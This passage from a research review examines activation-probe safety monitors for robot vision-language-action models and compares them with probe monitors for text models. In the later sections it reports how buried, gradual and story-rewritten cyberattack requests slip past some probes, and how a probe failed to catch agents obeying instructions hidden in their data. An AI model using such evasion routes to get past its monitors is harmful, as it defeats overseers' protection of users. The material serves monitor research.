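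OpenVLA-OFT completed 48 percent of its attempts but violated a limit in one in eight of those successes. Across all attempts, it violated a limit 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the small policy ACT. In one attempt to lift a pot, the robot succeeded but spent about 62 percent of the time in a warning or violation zone. Stronger models were generally safer, and the models that succeeded less often were no more cautious when they failed.

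Researchers could label a chunk with the lowest force margin that occurs while the robot carries it out. However, Lyu and colleagues report safe success and accumulated risk for the force tasks, not the forces themselves. They leave interaction with people and tests on real robots to future work.

The benchmark by Cui and colleagues counts contact with obstacles, but its 19,700 training demonstrations contain no collisions, so a probe could not learn from them what harmful contact looks like. Another benchmark, *ManiPhysicsBench*, estimates damage to objects using thresholds that nobody has yet checked on real objects.

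The SAFECAST study provides a little evidence that probes trained in simulation can work on hardware, but only for predicting task failure and after calibration on real runs. Predictions of contact force may well transfer less easily, because the force depends on details such as the softness of the fingertips. Li and colleagues list the transfer from simulation to reality among the future directions for VLA safety. Researchers can test it directly with the instrumented hand by freezing a probe trained in simulation and comparing its errors in simulation with its errors on the physical device.

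### Held-out data and baselines

Consecutive chunks from one attempt are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-duplicates in both the training and test data. Researchers should hold out whole objects, scenes and tasks, and at least one whole robot. Each split tests whether the probe generalizes to a different kind of change, and a probe may pass some and fail others. For example, a probe that works on new glasses in a familiar kitchen may have learned where in that kitchen the robot tends to squeeze, and could fail in a new kitchen.

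A new robot is probably the hardest case, because its weight, motors and fingertips all affect the force. For example, the force model of Tristram and colleagues predicted force sizes that were badly wrong on a different gripper. It would be fair to report the probe's score on a new robot twice, once with the probe unchanged and once after recalibrating its threshold on a few dozen contacts.

The probe also has to beat simpler predictors, trained and tested on the same splits:

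| Baseline | What it receives | What it means if it matches the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Vectors from a frozen image encoder | The look of the scene is enough |
| Instruction | Word counts | The wording gives the answer away, as in the household safety tests |
| Action chunk | Commanded movements and gripper targets | Fast or hard commands are enough |
| Geometry | Distances, speeds and masses | Ordinary mechanics predicts the force |

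The geometric baseline could be strong. *A Virtual Pressure and Force Sensor for Safety Evaluation* calculated the peak force and pressure of a collision at any point along a simulated robot's path and compared them with the ISO/TS 15066 limits. This calculation requires a model of the robot and the path, but no hidden states. A combined baseline should therefore use both the geometry and the chunk. If adding the probe's score to that baseline doesn't improve predictions on held-out trials, the probe isn't worth installing on a robot with good depth sensors, though it might still be useful on a robot without them.

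The test should also include several action chunks sampled from the same starting scene with different noise, because Bolla's detectors identified dangerous scenes but could barely distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones within them.

If the researchers also claim that the policy uses the probed signal, they have to change that signal and measure the force. They would shift the hidden states along the probe's weights by several amounts in both directions, and by equal amounts in random directions. If the claim is right, the force on the instrumented hand should rise and fall with the shift along the probe's weights, the random shifts should have no such effect, and the robot should still be able to deliver the glass. Using an instrumented hand lets the researchers test shifts meant to increase the force, which would be irresponsible with a person. Testing both directions would also reveal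 a reversed effect like the one Ahmed and colleagues found.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the probe passes these tests, detects 80 percent of dangerous chunks and flags 12 percent of safe ones. In a home, perhaps one chunk in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 chunks, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Safe** | 11,988 | 87,912 | 99,900 |
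| **Total** | 12,068 | 87,932 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 12,068 alarms, about 0.7 percent, are real. A π0 robot that computes 7,200 chunks an hour would raise about 870 alarms an hour, or one every four seconds, and about six would be real.

The same detector would look much better on a benchmark where danger is more common. If 21 percent of the cases were dangerous, as in OpenVLA-OFT's attempts on ForesightSafety-VLA, about 64 percent of the detector's alarms would be real. Its AUROC could be the same in both settings, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common danger is. For half of the alarms in the home to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 12 percent to about 0.08 percent, with the detector still catching the same share of dangerous cases.

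If one chunk in 1,000 is dangerous, researchers would need about 100,000 physical trials to observe 100 dangerous ones. A more practical approach is to measure detection in scenes arranged to be dangerous, measure false alarms during ordinary work, and combine the two rates with an estimate of how common danger is. If the probe detects 80 of 100 dangerous chunks, its true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent. The rate may also be lower in real use, because a hand deliberately placed in the robot's path is probably easier to detect than one that slips in from the side.

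### When a stop hides the outcome

In the tests so far, every chunk runs to the end. Once the monitor is in use, an alarm stops the robot, so nobody finds out what would have happened. For the robot in the table, the log would record 12,068 stops and 20 harmful contacts in the 87,932 chunks that ran. It would not show that 80 of the stops prevented harm and the rest were needless.

Retraining on such a log can make the monitor worse. If engineers use only the chunks that ran, the training data contain the 20 dangers the old probe missed and none of the 80 it caught, so the new probe may no longer detect those 80. If they label every stopped chunk as dangerous, the new probe learns to repeat the old one's 11,988 false alarms.

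Statisticians call an outcome censored when they know only a limit or range for it. In impact tests, Behrens and colleagues struck each person a little harder every time until it hurt. The pain threshold lay between the last painless impact and the first painful one, so they used the midpoint. Some people felt no pain even at the highest speed, which gave only a lower bound. When a robot is stopped, the force measured up to that point is also a lower bound. If the robot stops before contact, that force is zero, so the bound gives no information.

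Engineers can recover the missing outcomes by reconstructing some of the stopped scenes with an instrumented hand or a breakable object and running the stored chunks there. A random 5 percent of the stops would require about 600 replays and include about four real dangers, each representing 20 in the full log. Engineers have to draw the sample at random, or at least with known probabilities, because if they choose the stops that look most alarming, they will overestimate how often the monitor is right.

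### How little 300 safe trials prove

A developer may prefer a simpler argument: the monitored robot completed 300 trials and harmed nothing. If the true rate of harm per trial is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a result is $(1-p)^{300}$. For a rate of 1 percent, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If one trial in 100 caused harm, 300 trials would still pass without harm about 5 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence, 300 harmless trials therefore rule out only harm rates above about 1 percent. If each trial was a single action chunk, a 1 percent rate would mean 72 harmful chunks an hour at two chunks a second.

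As an approximation, $n$ trials without an event rule out rates above $3/n$. Showing that the rate of harm is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 harmless trials. Likewise, showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.08 percent takes about 3,750 safe chunks without an alarm.

This assumes independent trials, but 300 trials in ten kitchens are not fully independent. If something about a kitchen, such as a glass shelf at elbow height, reliably leads to harm, then after testing ten harmless kitchens, up to about 26 percent of all kitchens could still have this problem. Ten more harmless kitchens would lower that figure to 14 percent, while another 300 trials in the first ten would hardly change it.

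## How reading robot models differs from reading text-only models

Most methods in this field come from research on text models, where some companies already use probes in their products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

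### A probe for cyberattack requests

Security experts labelled short prompts as harmful, such as a question about how to carry out an SQL injection (an attack on a database), or harmless, such as a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax happened. Such harmless questions share much of their vocabulary with the harmful ones, so they test whether a probe recognises more than words.

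The researchers recorded a middle layer's hidden states at every token and trained several kinds of probe, mostly on short prompts. They then tested the probes on other material, including requests buried in whole code repositories, conversations that gradually turn malicious, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Buried attacks missed | Gradual attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
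|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 1.05% |
| Windowed probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.3% |

The linear probe missed nearly all the buried attacks because a short request barely changes an average over a huge prompt, much as a small glass barely changes an average over image patches. The windowed probe averages over only ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. Its overall error score, which counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, was 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for Gemini and 6.18 percent for the linear probe. The windowed probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini.

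### Labels and names

The experts could label a prompt by reading it, but to label a motor command they would also need to know the scene and the robot's body. The command "down 2 centimetres" may set a glass on a shelf or press it onto a child's hand.

Labels for text are much faster to produce than labels for robot actions. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, using records of software agents at work. A language model split each record into chunks and judged each chunk by a fixed set of policy questions, leaving it unlabelled if the answers implied different verdicts. This produced more than a million labelled training chunks. A robot that produced one chunk a minute, labelled using force sensors, would have to run continuously for almost two years to match that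 number.

Labels for text-only models are easier to get, but they record only whether a text breaks a policy. Any harm happens later and elsewhere. A robot's force sensor measures the harmful event itself, so a probe on a robot model has fewer labels but is tested against a more direct measure of harm.

Directions in the hidden states are also easier to interpret in text models, because researchers can look up which words a direction promotes, as Häon and colleagues did in the language layers of VLAs. An action expert doesn't output words. In *MolmoAct2* (2026), the expert's last layer converts each hidden state into 32 numbers that specify how to adjust one step of a noisy action chunk. A researcher might learn that a direction raises the third number, but not whether the resulting motion is careful. The same number can also control a different joint on another robot.

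Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, generate tokens, but each action token stands for a piece of motion, so the output stage doesn't supply words like "fragile" for naming features. Researchers have to name a feature by what happens in the scene when it is active.

### Withholding a reply and stopping a robot

Alfano and colleagues' system releases each token only after the probe has scored it. When the probe shared a graphics card with the model and there were 64 users, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Few users would notice the extra 97 milliseconds, but a robot that runs at 50 actions a second would carry out almost five actions in that time.

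Like a chatbot, a robot can hold back its output until a probe has scored it, and a linear probe needs less than a millisecond to score an action chunk. But rejecting a chunk can be riskier than withholding a chatbot's reply, because the robot may be holding a hot pan in mid-air. A sudden halt can slosh oil over the rim, and the gripper may drop the pan if it loses power. Black and colleagues point out that even pauses between chunks change how the robot moves, which puts it in situations unlike those in its training data. The scene may also change during a pause so that the chunk no longer fits it, a problem that *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) addresses.

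Stopping suddenly is most dangerous for robots that have to balance. The simplest emergency stop in industry, Stop Category 0, cuts the power immediately. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, point out that a walking humanoid would then fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. In their test cell, a light curtain and a safety controller tell the robot to stand still with its motors on. They built this external system from certified components, but the stop also depends on the robot's own balancing software, which is not certified.

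In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to bring a humanoid to a standstill, and two networks that predict from the robot's joint and motion sensors whether the stop will work. If either network predicts failure, the robot stops trying to stay upright and lets its joints yield in a damped fall. The stopping controller succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated starts. It became less reliable at higher speeds, and could recover only up to around 2 to 3 metres a second.

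A needless stop therefore does more harm than a needless refusal. The hypothetical monitor in the previous section stopped the robot 12,068 times in 100,000 chunks and prevented 80 dangerous chunks. If the robot were carrying hot pans and one stop in 100 caused a spill, the monitor would cause about 120 spills while preventing those 80 chunks.

A better response might be to set the pan down on a free burner. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) borrows this principle from car safety, where a faulty self-driving car should pull over rather than switch off. *SafeLoop* (2026) predicts how soon a hazard will occur, moves the arm back to a safe position and resumes the task. But recovery is hard to get right. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites work by Soddy and colleagues, who predicted a VLA's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved success.

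### How each action changes the next input

A text model also works in a loop, but the token added to its input is exactly the one it generated, and researchers can replay a conversation word for word. Alfano and colleagues ran recorded conversations through Beam, including some that other models had generated. A robot's next camera image depends not only on its action but also on friction, slipping objects and how people react. Researchers can replay the images through a VLA, but the recording can't show what would have happened after a different action.

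Errors can grow in such a loop. An arm that starts 0.1 millimetres off its path will be about 1 centimetre off after 100 steps if each step adds another 0.1 millimetres, but about 1.4 metres off if each step increases the existing error by 10 percent. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such exponential growth can be unavoidable when a smooth, deterministic policy learns continuous actions only from demonstrations, even in some systems where disturbances die out on their own. For discrete outputs such as words, earlier theory gives a much slower worst case, in which the error grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps.

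The theorem concerns worst cases, so π0's errors won't necessarily explode. The theorem's limits also don't apply to every policy that outputs actions in chunks or starts from random noise, and π0 does both. In the researchers' simulation, a policy that refined actions from noise did better than a plain imitator, and executing actions in chunks improved it further.

The loop also makes short tests of an intervention unreliable. Suppose an edit to the hidden states moves the gripper 1 millimetre to the left in each chunk. If the policy detects and corrects the displacement, the edit has almost no lasting effect. If it doesn't, the gripper is 2 centimetres off after 20 chunks, or ten seconds, which may be enough to knock over a glass. A test on a single chunk shows a shift of 1 millimetre in both cases. So Grant and colleagues count a sparse feature as a mechanism only if changing it has the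 same effect in complete rollouts. A monitor that intervenes raises a similar problem, because it can lead the robot into situations where nobody has tested the probe.

### VLAs that write out their reasoning

Some VLAs write a short plan before each action chunk, which gives a monitor text to read again. This is useful only if the text influences the action. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested this with DeepThinkVLA in simulation by swapping object names. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box" in the instruction, in the model's reasoning, or in both. They ran 600 attempts for each combination:

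| Instruction | Reasoning | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | – |
| Correct | Wrong object | −20.8 points |
| Wrong object | Generated from the wrong instruction | −85.8 points |
| Wrong object | Correct | −38.0 points |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost to the wrong instruction, so the reasoning text does influence the robot. But the instruction evidently also affects the action without passing through the reasoning, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss that influence. Trinh and colleagues had expected correct reasoning to leave a gap of only 5 to 15 points. They chose tasks in which only language determines the goal, and wrong reasoning did less damage in other tasks.

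A robot model can also write a correct plan and then make the wrong motion. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained π0 to write plans. On familiar tasks the plans were always correct, and most failures happened because the actions didn't follow them. In one example the plan was to pick up the soup, but the gripper picked up the cream cheese. Success improved by 8 percent when the researchers simulated several candidate motions and a vision-language model chose the one that best matched the plan.

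The evidence from driving is similar. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared a driving model before and after further training on 200 scenes. Its planned paths often became more accurate even where its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They argue that reasoning that matches the action may still be a rationalisation, because the model could have computed the action in another way.

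Written reasoning also slows VLAs down. According to *TacitVLA* (2026), VLAs that reason in text make 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second, compared with 3 to 4 for the same design without it. Several developers therefore train their models on reasoning text but don't have them generate it on the robot. Others move the reasoning into hidden states, so a monitor has to read those instead of text. *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) acknowledges that this makes the reasoning harder to read, and uses probes to recover information about geometry and task progress from it.

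Even a faithful plan leaves out much of what matters for safety. "Turn the knob on the stove" doesn't specify how hard the gripper will press or whether it will pass someone's hand on the way.

### What carries over, and whether the difference is one of degree

The main tools for reading text-only models, including linear probes, sparse autoencoders and causal tests, also work on VLAs with modest changes, and some lessons about how to train them probably carry over too. Alfano and colleagues found that probes trained on a label for each chunk were better at locating harm within a record, while probes trained on one label for the whole record were better at detecting whether it contained any. A robot monitor has to identify when harm occurs, which is a reason to label individual action chunks instead of whole rollouts.

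The trained probes themselves are less likely to transfer. A detector for harmful text misses many physically dangerous instructions because the two kinds of harm lie along partly different directions. A probe that compares possible actions also needs weights that depend on the action. Two-stage monitoring doesn't transfer easily either. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by sending Gemini the 8 percent of prompts with the most uncertain probe scores. For a π0 robot that computes 7,200 chunks an hour, referring 8 percent would mean one referral about every six seconds, and the robot would have to wait or keep moving until each answer arrived.

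Arguably, all these differences are a matter of degree, because software agents also act on a changing world. Black and colleagues place robots alongside models that run terminal commands and browse the web. In one of Alfano and colleagues' simulated examples, a user asks an agent to overwrite a company's billing records so that nobody can recover them. Whether this action is harmful depends on the situation, and it is irreversible. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's response, which contained the command, while a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 flagged neither.

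Software agents also run into the same statistical trouble. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether a probe could predict that an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao also calculates how false alarms add up when a monitor takes several readings during one task. With a 5 percent rate per reading and ten independent readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is

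$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A π0 robot reaches ten readings in five seconds. Consecutive chunks are similar, so the readings are not independent and the true figure would probably be lower, but the problem is the same.

The objection is largely right about feedback, irreversible actions and thresholds, but less convincing about stopping. A software agent can usually wait while someone reviews its next command, and developers can often try the command in an isolated copy of the system. Robot developers have no exact copy of the kitchen to test in, and a pan keeps its heat and momentum while the monitor runs. But how easily a system can stop depends on the task as much as on the type of model. A robot arm bolted to a table and holding a dry sponge can stop at almost any moment, while interrupting a software agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable.

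Contact force is the clearest qualitative difference between robot models and text-only models. A gripper's position command does not specify the resulting force, whereas a text agent's command is complete as written, and a reviewer who knows the system can often work out what it will do.
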